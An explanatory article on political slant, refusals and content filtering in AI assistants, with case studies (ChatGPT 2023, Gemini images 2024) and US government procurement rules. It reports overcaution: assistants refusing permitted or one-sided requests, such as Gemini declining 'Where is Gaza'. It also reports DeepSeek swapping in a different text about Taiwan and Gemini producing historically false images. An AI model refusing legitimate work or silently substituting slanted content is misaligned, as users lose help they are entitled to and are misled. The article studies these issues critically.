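# Political slant and refusals in AI assistants: what "woke" and "unfiltered" describe, and why the labels are disputed

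## Slant, refusal and filtering: three different behaviours

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's xAI's Grok, reply to written requests in ordinary language. Critics have complained about their political replies since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. They call one assistant "woke" or "censored" and another "neutral" or "unfiltered", often without saying which behaviour they mean. An assistant can favour one side in what it writes, decline to answer, or produce a reply that a separate program then blocks. Any of these can happen without the others.

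*What's woke?* (VanDreew, Phillips and colleagues, 2025) traces "woke" to Black civil rights activists of the 1960s, who used it to mean awareness of systemic oppression. The word returned with the protests over police killings in the 2010s, and the American right then took it over to mock progressive politics in general. Musk applied it to AI within weeks of ChatGPT's release, in a post that The Daily Beast quotes: "The danger of training AI to be woke—in other words, lie—is deadly". By 2025 the word was in the title of a presidential order on the AI that US agencies may buy, though an engineer interviewed in *Is Your Chatbot Really 'Woke'?* (Becher, 2025) called "woke AI" a political frame and not a technical term.

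The complaint that popularised the label was about a refusal. In February 2023 a tweet with 29 million views showed ChatGPT declining to write a poem about Donald Trump's positive attributes and then writing one about Joe Biden's. Albergotti (2023), in *How ChatGPT inadvertently learned to avoid talking about Trump*, distinguished two allegations by conservatives, that OpenAI staff had deliberately installed refusals and that they had programmed the answers ChatGPT did give to lean left. The missing poem is evidence only about the first, and weak evidence, because it doesn't show what anyone intended. The two ideas were soon conflated anyway. Oremus, in *Elon Musk promised an anti-'woke' chatbot. It's not going as planned*, described Musk's plan for his own chatbot as "edgy, unfiltered and anti-'woke'", as though fewer refusals and less slant necessarily went together.

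### Where the behaviour comes from

An assistant begins as a language model trained on an enormous collection of documents to predict the next fragment of text. Most of these documents have nothing to do with politics. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the collections behind three openly documented models and classed about 5.4% of the documents as left- or right-leaning. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one.

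A model fresh from this stage continues text rather than answering it. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which the model may follow with a question about the capital of Germany. Post-training turns the model into an assistant. Developers first show it requests paired with good replies. Then people rank several replies to the same request, and the developers adjust the model towards the kind of reply that ranks well. Post-training shapes the model's manner and much of what it declines. The people who write the ranking rules therefore decide what counts as a good answer to a political question.

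Researchers disagree about how much of the political leaning each stage contributes, and the evidence does not justify blaming either stage alone. Ceron and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.88 on average) between the positions in the training text and those the models expressed across eight policy issues. The one model they could follow through every stage already leaned the same way before post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, report nearly the opposite for attitudes to countries. They asked seven models, in versions from before and after post-training, which of two countries had acted more justifiably in an invented incident. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral on China before post-training and favoured it afterwards at odds of about 18 to 1. The results need not conflict, because the first study covers issues such as welfare and migration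 while the second covers nations. A correlation over eight issues also cannot establish a cause, and Bladon and Bent grant that an untuned model may have a leaning that their multiple-choice test does not detect.

Developers can add two further layers without retraining the model. One is the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. The essay *How to Prevent Woke AI* rates how easily a developer could use each layer to steer answers. It rates system prompts as probably the easiest effective method, but describes its ratings as largely "vibe-based".

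A content filter is a separate program that checks prompts or replies and blocks some of them. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) fed 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to the filter that OpenAI offers developers. It flagged 2.4% of them, and violence accounted for 81.5% of the flagged content. One flagged passage, from material on Biden's family, described the car accident that killed his first wife and daughter. The fatal crash was a more likely trigger than politics, but a user who ran into that block could easily suspect a political reason.

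A learned refusal, a system prompt instruction and a filter can look identical to an outsider. Timoneda observes that developers disclose only part of the process, so an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given reply. "Unfiltered" is therefore a poor description, even when used sincerely. Removing the filter leaves every refusal the model learned in post-training and does not change how it words its answers.

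### Slant and the kinds of refusal

Political slant is a systematic tendency of an assistant's answers to favour one political side in content, emphasis or wording. Suppose a user asks whether the country should admit fewer immigrants. The assistant replies that immigrants fill labour shortages and found businesses, and adds that some people feel anxious about housing. Every sentence may be true, but the reply gives reasons against admitting fewer immigrants and presents the other side only as a feeling. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates four ways in which a reply can tilt: treating one position as the only defensible one, using loaded contrasts or hedging one side more than the other, omitting one side's facts or arguments, and passing moral judgement beyond the evidence. The immigration reply hedges unevenly, and it probably also omits facts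 or arguments for admitting fewer immigrants.

"Systematic" matters in that definition because single replies vary a great deal, so a screenshot of one lopsided answer is weak evidence of how the model will answer next time. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models write passages for, against and neutrally about 14 topics in 16 languages, then measured where each neutral passage fell between the two sides. About 88% of the variation was between passages that the same model wrote in the same language on the same topic. Most of that variation came from how the researchers had worded the request.

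A refusal is a reply that declines all or part of a request. If a user asks for a speech in favour of stricter deportation rules, an assistant might refuse explicitly by apologising and saying it cannot help with political content. It might also refuse by evasion, sending back a balanced overview of immigration policy instead of the speech. Dai and colleagues call evasive replies non-explicit refusals and leave them out of their headline rates. A reply can also be both a refusal and a slanted answer. In one case, the researchers asked DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant, to repeat a text about Taiwan, and it returned a different text calling Taiwan an "inalienable part of China".

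Timoneda uses a broader definition of refusal, which includes any reply that takes no position when the user has asked for one. This is defensible because a user who presses for a view and gets a survey of views has not received what they asked for. But two studies that define refusal differently can report very different rates for the same assistant, and both can be right by their own definitions.

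One-sided refusal means declining requests from or about one political side more often than matching requests from the other. For example, an assistant might refuse to write a slogan for a march for tighter borders but agree to write one for a march to welcome refugees. Researchers test for this with pairs of prompts that differ only in the side they take, or by keeping the request the same and changing who asks. Timoneda used the second method in 7,500 scripted conversations. On abortion, Claude took a position 35% of the time for strongly conservative users and almost never for anyone else, so the imbalance does not always run in the direction that "woke" implies.

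Over-refusal is declining a request that the developer's own rules allow. For example, a student asks how many people applied for asylum last year, and the assistant says immigration is too sensitive to discuss. That refusal favours neither political side. Because the standard is the company's own rules, the same reply could be a mistake at one company and correct at another. The Trump poem case seems to have been both one-sided and an over-refusal. OpenAI researchers classed such cases as "refusals" that should have been answers, and Albergotti's sources said the company had never made a rule or done any training specifically to avoid Trump. Albergotti guessed that human raters had marked down incendiary text, that much incendiary text mentions Trump, and that the model had wrongly learned to avoid him.

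### Three quantities

Take 100 requests for essays from the political left and 100 matching ones from the right. Write rL for the share of left-side requests that an assistant refuses and rR for the share of right-side requests. The mean refusal rate, (rL + rR)/2, measures how much the assistant refuses overall. The refusal gap, rR − rL, measures whose requests it refuses more; a positive gap means the right does worse. The slant of the answers actually given needs a score for each essay. Let a grader mark every completed essay from 0 to 10 for how well it argues its case, and subtract the right-side average from the left-side average, so that a positive figure again favours the left. Three invented assistants might come out like this:

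| Assistant | Left-side refusals | Right-side refusals | Mean refusal rate | Refusal gap | Average marks, left and right | Slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0 | 8 and 8 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 35 | 20% | 30 points | 8 and 8 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 8 and 6 | 2 |

B refuses half as many requests as A, but only B's refusals are one-sided. Someone who objects to "censorship" should prefer B. Despite this imbalance, so should a right-wing user who cares only about getting essays, because B refuses 35 of the right's requests and A refuses 40. Someone who objects to unequal treatment should prefer A. C can truthfully be called both "unfiltered" and slanted, because it refuses nothing and has no filter but still writes better essays for the left.

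A gap of zero can also hide unequal treatment. A's 40 refusals on each side might fall on the same 40 pairs, in which case each pair is treated equally. But if they fall on different pairs, 80 of the 100 pairs consist of one essay and one refusal, with requests from the left refused on 40 topics and requests from the right on another 40, and the differences cancel out in the average. That is a reason to grade pair by pair, as Amayuelas and colleagues did with a procedure adapted from Anthropic's measure of even-handedness, which compares the depth and quality of the replies to both requests in a pair. Their grader, a language model, passed a pair if the assistant had helped both sides equally or declined both equally.

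It failed 14.5% of 12,318 pairs, with the highest failure rates on gender, immigration and climate change. Four of the 11 models had returned at most one refusal in 6,720 responses, and they too were less even-handed on those three topics than on the rest, so some real models resemble C. Three graders from different developers agreed on the topics and the direction of the problem, but its size is less certain because they passed between 85.9% and 97.2% of the same pairs. Low refusal rates are common in writing tasks. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a study of Sweden's 2026 election, classed 1,301 of 146,350 outputs (0.9%) as refusals and counted them separately from stance.

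Keeping slant and refusal separate matters because slant can be measured only on the answers given, and refusals change which answers those are. Suppose the 35 right-side requests that B refuses are the most hard-line ones, and that B would have written those essays badly, for a mark of 4. If B had answered everything, the right-side average would have been (65 × 8 + 35 × 4)/100 = 6.6, and the slant 1.4 (assuming the five missing left-side essays would have been as good as the others). Because B refuses those requests, its measured slant is 0. If its developer removed the refusals, the gap in refusals would close and right-wing users would get 35 more essays, but the measured slant would rise to 1.4.

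No way of counting refusals removes the difficulty. Scoring each refusal as 0 gives B averages of 7.6 and 5.2 and an apparent slant of 2.4, which again mixes refusal with slant. Excluding the models that refuse most changes the sample. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), which put a Swiss political questionnaire to dozens of models, left out four that refused more than a quarter of the items, including Gemini 3.1 Pro at 83.6%, so its averages cover only models that answered most items. A more cautious approach, which Timoneda takes, is to put bounds on the result. B's missing essays could have scored anything from 0 to 10, and filling them in at the extremes puts its slant between 1.1 points in favour of the right and 2.9 in favour of the left, even with a mean refusal rate of only 20%.

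## What critics on different sides complain about

Most public complaints about AI assistants describe a single incident in detail. Such a complaint can establish that something happens, but not how often or to whom.

### The first complaints about ChatGPT

In January 2023 the journalist Nate Hochman asked ChatGPT for a series of short stories and published the results in National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. Several of his requests formed rough pairs:

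| Story that ChatGPT refused to write | Story that it wrote |
|---|---|
| Trump beats Biden in 2020 | Hillary Clinton beats Trump |
| Trump lost because of voter fraud | Stacey Abrams lost the 2018 race for governor of Georgia because of voter suppression |
| Joe Biden is corrupt | Donald Trump is corrupt |
| Drag queen story hour is bad for children | Drag queen story hour is good for children |

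This complaint is about one-sided refusal, and the pairs are better evidence for it than a single screenshot would be. The corruption pair is the clearest, because ChatGPT declined partly on the ground that Biden "is a public figure", which is equally true of Trump. The first pair is weaker, because the two stories differ in more than their politics. Harrison Dupré, in *Conservatives Furious, Claiming ChatGPT Has “Gone Woke”*, argued that ChatGPT was declining narratives that had already damaged democracy and led to deaths, which isn't true of an imaginary Clinton victory. That defence is weaker for the Abrams story, which also blames a lost election on foul play. Hochman listed other refusals, such as a story about vaccine side effects, but gave no left-wing counterpart for them, so they are evidence of refusal but not of unequal treatment.

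Other complaints from those weeks were about answers ChatGPT gave. Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023) recounts an exchange that the reporter Aaron Sibarium posted, in which ChatGPT said it would let a nuclear bomb kill millions rather than utter a racial slur that would defuse it. The objection was to the moral judgement in that answer.

At the same time, other critics complained of the reverse. Gaumond and Wittes (2023), in *It Was Smart for an AI*, tested ChatGPT's assurance that it wouldn't write offensive content and reported that it "keeps on writing bigoted content". Both complaints can be accurate, since an assistant can be too strict with some requests and too lenient with others. But because Hochman looked for refusals of right-wing ideas and Gaumond and Wittes looked for bigotry, neither started with a fair sample of what people ask, and their results can't show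 how often either problem occurs.

OpenAI replied in February 2023 with *How should AI systems behave*, which includes part of its instructions to the people who rate ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI told them not to favour any political group, and called any bias that emerged anyway "bugs, not features". This responds to the charge that the bias was intentional, but does not rebut Hochman's examples.

### Google's Gemini images, February 2024

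Google's case is better documented because the company admitted the fault. In early February 2024, it added a tool to Gemini that drew pictures of people. According to Robertson's *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, a former Google employee posted results for "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman" that showed mostly or only people of colour, and right-wing accounts then asked for historical figures. One of Robertson's colleagues requested a German soldier in 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. For a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini returned what appeared to be Black and Native American women, although the first woman senator served in 1922.

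Gemini also refused some requests, including Robertson's for a picture of an American president from the 1800s and another reporter's for a picture of Vikings. Some of these refusals may have been hasty fixes, since Robertson encountered them after the complaints had spread. *The Gemini Incident Continues* describes a more lopsided pattern, in which Gemini scolded users who asked for pictures of white people but readily drew people of other races. In The Spectator, Mounk made a similar comparison using the pictures Gemini produced. It drew residents of Nigeria as black Africans and Chinese kings as Asian men, but its top results for an English king included a woman and a black man.

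Results also varied between users. When Robertson asked for the Founding Fathers, Gemini's pictures showed mostly white people, with few exceptions, while critics were posting pictures with almost no white people in them. The critics' screenshots show that Gemini produced such images, but not how often requests went wrong.

The probable mechanism, according to Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*, is that Gemini rewrote the user's request to ask for more diverse people before drawing anything, as OpenAI's image tool also did. Developers did this because image models learn from captioned pictures and reproduce the imbalances in them. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* cites a study in which OpenAI's earlier DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for words such as "CEO" or "director".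 Varying race is reasonable when a request leaves it open, as "a CEO" does, but Gemini also varied it when the request mostly didn't, as with a German soldier in 1943.

Google paused Gemini's generation of pictures of people on 22 February. The next day, in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, its senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan (2024) attributed the false images and the refusals to different faults. He wrote that Gemini produced the false images because Google had tuned it to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was plainly wrong. The model had also become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused harmless requests that it treated as sensitive. Raghavan denied that Google had wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any group.

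Many conservatives did not accept that this was an accident. Musk accused Google of "racist, anti-civilisational programming", as Eastern Mirror (2024) reported, and From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* attributed the results to deliberate tuning towards "far-left ideology". Other critics saw a botched correction. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team until the company fired her, argued in Time that Google should have worked out beforehand what people would ask for, including historical scenes, instead of applying one rule to every request. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that the problem was solvable but Google's staff probably hadn't had the resources to solve it in the time available.

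The botched-correction account explains Gemini's pictures well without assuming hostility to white people, but it explains the written answers less well. Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, at first accused Google of timidity. He changed his mind after users found that Gemini wouldn't help promote meat or write a brief for fossil fuels, and that it gave no clear answer when asked whether Hitler or the repeal of US net neutrality rules had done more harm. He reasoned that a company afraid of criticism would not let its product express such views, and he blamed Google's internal culture. The New York Times' *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?* (2024) gives another example, from the journalist Tim Carney, in which Gemini would argue for having no children but not for having a large family. Excess caution could explain the refusals on meat and fossil fuels, but it does not by itself explain why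 Gemini refused only one side of Carney's pair. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, acknowledged faults in text as well as images. In a memo reprinted in The Star's *Google CEO blasts ‘unacceptable’ Gemini image generation failure* (2024), he wrote that some responses had "shown bias" and promised better testing before launch.

None of this establishes whether Google's staff intended these pictures. They meant to change how people appeared in pictures, but Google says they did not mean to produce these results. *How to Prevent Woke AI* defines "woke AI" as deliberate manipulation that favours or excludes a viewpoint, and counts Gemini as the most notorious example. Someone who accepts Raghavan's account could use the same definition and conclude that Gemini does not qualify.

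Five weeks after the pause, the technology site Gizmodo asked five assistants 20 contentious questions. In its results, which Quartz republished, Gemini declined ten, including "Where is Gaza" and whether undocumented immigrants help America's GDP. ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI each declined the same three, on pornography sites, hotwiring cars and extracting a drug. Grok declined none. Gizmodo called its test inconclusive, but the result suggests that a company can respond to complaints about slant by having its assistant refuse more questions.

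### Progressive values built in

Conservatives can object to the slant of AI assistants without alleging a conspiracy at Google or OpenAI. In a second article, in National Review (2023), Hochman granted that no AI system can be neutral about values and asked who should choose them. His example was ChatGPT's statement that "Transgender women are women". In a Pew survey of May 2022, 60% of Americans said that sex assigned at birth determines whether someone is a man or a woman, up from 54% in 2017. Hochman argued that a company that has its assistant state the opposite as settled is closing a debate that its side has not won.

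Some of Hochman's critics suspected that the screenshots were fake. Nathan Robinson, the editor of the left-wing magazine Current Affairs, replied that ChatGPT wasn't left-wing and that Hochman was wrong. Vice's *Conservatives Are Panicking About AI Bias, Think ChatGPT Has Gone ‘Woke’* accused conservatives of ignoring such systems' much better documented bias against minorities. Hochman answered that his critics were admitting the slant and calling it a good thing.

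Robinson's reply works for some of the examples. Trump lost in 2020, and an assistant that says so is not taking sides. The reply does not work for the meaning of "woman", because people who agree on all the biological facts still disagree about it. Hochman's poll is evidence that the question is contested, which is a reason for an assistant to present both views. But developers can't use the poll to settle the answer, because an assistant that followed majority opinion would have to change its position from survey to survey and from country to country.

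Critics have since extended the charge from assistants' answers to the companies that make them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of trying to "backdoor woke AI" through regulation as well as through Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this inaccurate, according to Becher.

### Pressure from the Trump administration

Liberal critics fear that companies will now tilt their assistants to the right to please the government. In July 2025, when Trump signed the order on "woke AI" in federal agencies, the Democratic senator Edward Markey wrote to the heads of six AI companies. In the letter to Google's parent company, Markey (2025) argued that the government should not use its power as a customer to push companies towards particular political viewpoints. This argument applies even if the assistants do lean left, because it concerns who may correct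 them. A press release from Markey's office, *Markey says Trump’s AI Action Plan and Executive Order are “factually baseless and patently unconstitutional”* (2025), also accused Republicans of a double standard, citing a Grok response that said xAI trained it to "appeal to the right". That response is poor evidence, because an assistant's description of its own training is also generated text and may be false.

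Others doubted that companies would resist the order. In an Associated Press story carried by MarketBeat, a civil rights advocate said tech companies were already capitulating to other Trump directives. In *Trump’s order to make chatbots anti-woke is unconstitutional, senator says*, the legal scholar Genevieve Lakier suggested that companies might be too eager for government contracts, or too afraid of retaliation, to challenge the order.

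Conservatives reply that political pressure on AI companies predates this administration. From the New World linked Gemini's tuning to President Biden's executive order on AI, and *How to Prevent Woke AI* lists official and activist demands for diversity among the reasons companies restrict their models. If so, the objection to government pressure applies to both parties. The evidence that companies are giving in to Trump is also ambiguous. *OpenAI is rethinking how AI models handle controversial topics* reported that in early 2025 OpenAI expanded the Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, from about ten pages to 63 and made "intellectual freedom" one of its main principles. OpenAI could have done this to appease Trump or in response to two years of complaints about refusals. The fear that companies will give in is largely a prediction, and only comparing responses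 to the same requests before and after a change could test it.

### Refusal itself as the problem

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, objects to refusals whichever political side they affect. *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2024) compared the usage policies of six chatbots with Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty. Article 19 allows a limit on speech only if people can tell from the rule what it forbids, the rule serves a recognised aim such as public health or the protection of reputations, and it restricts no more than that aim requires. The paper found that no company's policies met this standard. Google, for example, prohibited "content that promotes or encourages hatred" without defining which groups the rule protected.

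The researchers acknowledge that the treaty does not bind companies. But they argue that a handful of firms decide what most users can get chatbots to write, and that a chatbot's reply goes only to the person who asked for it. They conclude that rules for chatbots should be looser than rules for social media, but they found that the chatbot rules were stricter.

They also tested five of the chatbots with 28 prompts each. Ten asked for the arguments behind a controversial view, and 18 asked for Facebook posts taking one side or the other on nine questions. The chatbots refused about 41% of the prompts. Sorting the published results for the posts into pairs gives 45 pairs across the five chatbots:

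| Outcome for the two opposing posts | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both refused | 21 |
| One written, one refused | 13 |
| Both written | 11 |

In all 13 pairs where the chatbot refused only one side, it wrote the post for the position more common on the American left, such as letting transgender women compete in women's tournaments or keeping abortion legal. The results support the conservative complaint as well as the free-speech one, though the chatbot refused both sides more often than it refused one. The researchers picked the questions themselves and call their evidence anecdotal, so the results justify larger tests but don't reliably estimate how often such refusals happen.

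Such counts can easily mislead. OpenAI's content filter flagged only one of the 28 prompts, while ChatGPT refused eight, so most of its refusals probably came from the model's training. And when the researchers asked a chatbot called Pi why some people oppose transgender athletes in women's tournaments, it wrote 55 words on the reasons and 92 on why they were wrong. The researchers counted this as an answer, though a user might reasonably consider it slanted.

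The follow-up by Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) tested eight models on 64 prompts each. Anthropic's acceptance rate had risen from 36% to 73%, Google's from 46% to 91% and OpenAI's from 71% to 80%, although the longer list of prompts makes the comparison inexact. Grok 4 accepted every prompt, while Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepted 53%. Only Qwen and DeepSeek refused to set out the arguments for a view, and they did so only on subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre. The American left-right divide therefore does not explain every political refusal. The researchers submitted each prompt once and only in English.

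The written rules had improved less than the models. Seven of the eight companies had a policy on hate speech, but only the French company Mistral AI specified exactly whom its policy protected. The eighth company, xAI, had no policy, so its users had no clear rule to rely on.

The researchers accept some limits because companies have their own freedom of expression and reputations to protect. But they would rather an assistant write what the user asked for and add context or opposing facts. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, published by Meta's Oversight Board in 2026, addresses refusals to help people criticise governments.

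### Limits as protection from harm

AI ethics researchers point out that an untouched model is not neutral. It reproduces the prejudices in its training material, as DALL-E 2 did when it depicted executives as white men, and a developer who leaves those prejudices alone has also made a choice. Harrison Dupré quoted Os Keyes, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Washington, as saying that anyone who builds software makes political choices about whom it will serve and whose values it will represent. In ChatGPT's case, Keyes said, the answer was "apparently 'not the far-right'".

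Hochman's poll fairly counters that last remark, as does a 2023 Gallup poll cited by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, in which 69% of Americans wanted transgender athletes to compete only on teams matching their birth gender. A view that most of a country holds is not far-right, though it may still hurt people. So a defence based on harm has to be made topic by topic. It is strong for a false story about a stolen election, which people have acted on violently, and weaker for a post about sports rules.

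Mitchell's version of the defence is harder to answer because she granted, in Time, that Gemini had failed. She argued that developers should do more careful ethics work and distinguish a user who wants history from one who wants variety. The free-speech researchers also object to crude rules, but they and Mitchell differ over what to do when a careful rule still leaves a request that could hurt someone. The ethicist Cindy Friedman raised a further worry with Becher, that governments which decide which truths are acceptable may erase marginalised voices.

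### One refusal under three names

Claude 2, an early version of Anthropic's assistant, refused all 18 requests for Facebook posts in the 2024 test and answered all ten requests for arguments. To a free-speech researcher this is censorship, and Claude got the worst score of the five chatbots for it. Someone worried about harm could call the same replies cautious, since Claude would explain a view but would not produce campaign material for it. The replies also look neutral, because Claude was the only one of the five that never wrote for one side and refused the other.

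"Unfiltered" divides people in a similar way. Grok's willingness to answer everything helped xAI to first place in the 2025 free-speech ranking. In Gizmodo's test the same willingness extended to hotwiring a car. Jonathan Greenblatt, the head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, warned in Fortune (2023) that separate "woke" and "based" assistants would fragment AI as social media had already fragmented. ("Based" is the approving conservative opposite of "woke".)

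The word "unfiltered" can also mislead people about how such assistants are made. Full Fact's *How to stop AI chatbots going rogue* points out that when a developer tells an assistant to be more provocative, its tone comes from more human interference rather than less. In an extreme case, Platformer reported that the right-wing platform Gab launched 91 chatbots in early 2024 with explicit instructions to deny the Holocaust and call climate change a scam.

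## How US government texts define the problem

In July 2025 President Trump turned complaints about "woke" assistants into conditions for selling AI to US agencies. The White House budget office then wrote its own rules, as did the government's central purchasing agency and the Pentagon, and the wording changed at almost every step. Some of these texts deal with slant, some with refusals, and others with limits on use, which are terms in a supplier's contract or policy that forbid customers to do certain things with the product. These limits are separate from how the assistant behaves, since a company can forbid its customers to plan burglaries and still sell them an assistant that would write the plan.

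### The executive order

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, contains the word "woke" only in its title. It allows agencies to buy only language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, to put accuracy and objectivity first, and to indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not bias their responses towards "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

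DEI is the only dogma that the order names, though the words "such as" leave room for an agency to object to a right-wing dogma too. The order defines DEI broadly, to include distorting facts about race or sex, discriminating by race or sex, manipulating how the races and sexes appear in a model's output, and the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory", unconscious bias and systemic racism. Distorting facts is a fault whatever one's politics, but incorporating a concept is much less clear, because an assistant that explains to a personnel officer how psychologists test for unconscious bias has arguably incorporated it.

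Trump's three examples of biased AI, none of which names the model, describe three different behaviours:

| Example in the order | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| A model changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings in pictures | Inaccurate, arguably slanted output |
| A model refused to celebrate white people's achievements in pictures but did so for other races | One-sided refusal |
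| A model said a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse | Moral judgement in an answer |

Two of the order's three examples concern images, but its definition of a large language model covers models that produce "natural-language responses". Trump left the budget office to advise agencies on when to apply the principles to other AI models.

Neither principle mentions refusals, although one of the order's examples is a refusal. Refusing only one side's requests probably breaches the neutrality principle, because it tilts the responses. An assistant that refuses 40% of requests from each side seems to comply with that principle. It doesn't obviously breach the truth-seeking principle either, because a refusal contains nothing false. The order therefore does little for people who complain that assistants refuse too much.

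Under the second sentence of the neutrality principle, developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs. The word "intentionally" narrows this rule considerably. Ceron and colleagues found that a model may already lean one way before post-training, and a developer who leaves that leaning alone has not obviously encoded it on purpose. It is harder to say whether Gemini's pictures, evidently the order's first example, break the rule. The answer depends on whether "intentionally" applies to Google's instruction to vary people's race or to the false pictures that resulted.

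The same sentence makes an exception for judgments that are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". The first half protects ordinary political writing, so an assistant may write a partisan speech for someone who asks for one. The second half covers judgments that users can easily find out about, and Trump told the budget office to let suppliers comply by disclosing a model's system prompt, specifications or test results. Taken alone, this would permit an openly slanted assistant, such as one with published instructions to favour free trade. But the principle's first sentence still requires a neutral tool, and the order does not explain how the exception fits with that requirement.

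Agencies must write the principles into their contracts. If a supplier fails to fix a breach within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. The rules apply only to government purchases. For the private market, the order recommends that the government "be hesitant to regulate" what models do.

### The budget office's memo

The budget office's guidance on the order, memo M-26-04 of December 2025, has the much blander title *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). The memo, by the office's director, Russell Vought, uses "woke" only when citing the order's name. It quotes the order's neutrality principle only as far as "ideological dogmas", omitting the words "such as DEI", and does not mention DEI anywhere else. The order still binds agencies, so the memo changes the emphasis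 more than the law, but an official who works from the memo alone will not see any ideology singled out.

Vought relies on disclosure, requiring every agency that buys a language model to request four things from the supplier: its acceptable use policy, the technical summaries known as model, system or data cards, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more can request the system prompt, the kinds of output that content filters restrict, and any changes made to satisfy a foreign government. It can also request the methods and results of the supplier's own bias tests, so a company can offer these as evidence of compliance. Vought gives paired prompts on political topics as an example of such a test.

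These disclosures could help an agency tell the behaviours apart. An acceptable use policy sets limits on use, a list of filtered outputs shows what a separate program blocks, and paired prompts can reveal both slant and one-sided refusal. Vought set no pass mark for any of them. If an agency learned that a model refuses 12% of right-wing requests and 7% of left-wing ones, it would still have to decide whether that five-point gap breaks the rules. He recognised that the principles matter more for some tools than others, and suggested that truth-seeking would probably be more relevant than neutrality for software that summarises cybersecurity incidents.

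Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo expires after two years unless the office extends it. It exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to those systems where feasible.

### The contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the federal government, had to turn the two principles into contract terms. Its first attempt, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was a draft clause released in March that covered refusals and limits on use as well as slant. It repeated the two principles and named DEI. It also gave the government a licence to use a supplier's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and provided that the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies.

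GSA undid much of the refusal term by adding that it did not require suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that store what the model has learned. In joint comments with allied groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF, 2026), a digital rights organisation, objected that the two provisions contradicted each other because a model's training may itself restrict what it will do. On that reading, the draft banned refusals that come from a content filter or a system prompt but allowed those learned in post-training, even though an official using the model could not tell them apart.

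The draft was also inconsistent about safety limits. Suppliers would have had to warn the government within seven days of any change that materially weakened "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints" affecting lawful use, so GSA evidently wanted some of those constraints kept. The draft also left out the exception in Trump's order for judgments that users request or can see, which made its ban on encoding judgments stricter than the order's.

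GSA published a revised draft in June. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, compared the two versions for the law firm Jenner & Block. GSA had removed the terms on refusals and lawful purposes but tightened the duty of neutrality:

| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | Suppliers make "commercial efforts" to ensure neutrality; DEI named | Suppliers must ensure neutrality; no dogma named |
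| Refusals | No refusals based on a supplier's discretionary policies | Ban removed |
| Limits on use | Government may use the system for any lawful purpose | Government may use it for the purposes in the contract |

The June version also listed ways a supplier might introduce ideological content, including training data selection, fine-tuning and system prompts, so a supplier could no longer defend a slanted model by saying that nobody had written a slanted instruction. In return, suppliers gained some protection. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a supplier would owe removal costs only if it had received written notice of a breach and failed to fix it, and the government would have to disclose enough for the supplier to understand the finding.

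Refusals remained relevant. Pullin and colleagues advised contractors to record government questions that their models declined, for use in their comments to GSA and as evidence if someone later questioned their compliance.

GSA had received more than 75 comments by the August deadline. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, which sells the government software for running other companies' models, wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Palantir called it "irrational" to hold a platform responsible for everything a third party's system does, because the system's output varies from one run to the next. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members could not generally "guarantee model neutrality". Nvidia, the chip maker, complained that the rule would shut out publishers of open models, who may have no relationship with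 the government.

These companies have a commercial interest in lighter duties, but they are right about the practical limits on resellers. Although a reseller can change a system prompt and add a filter, it usually can't change how a model learned to describe immigration or abortion, and it may not know how the developer trained the model.

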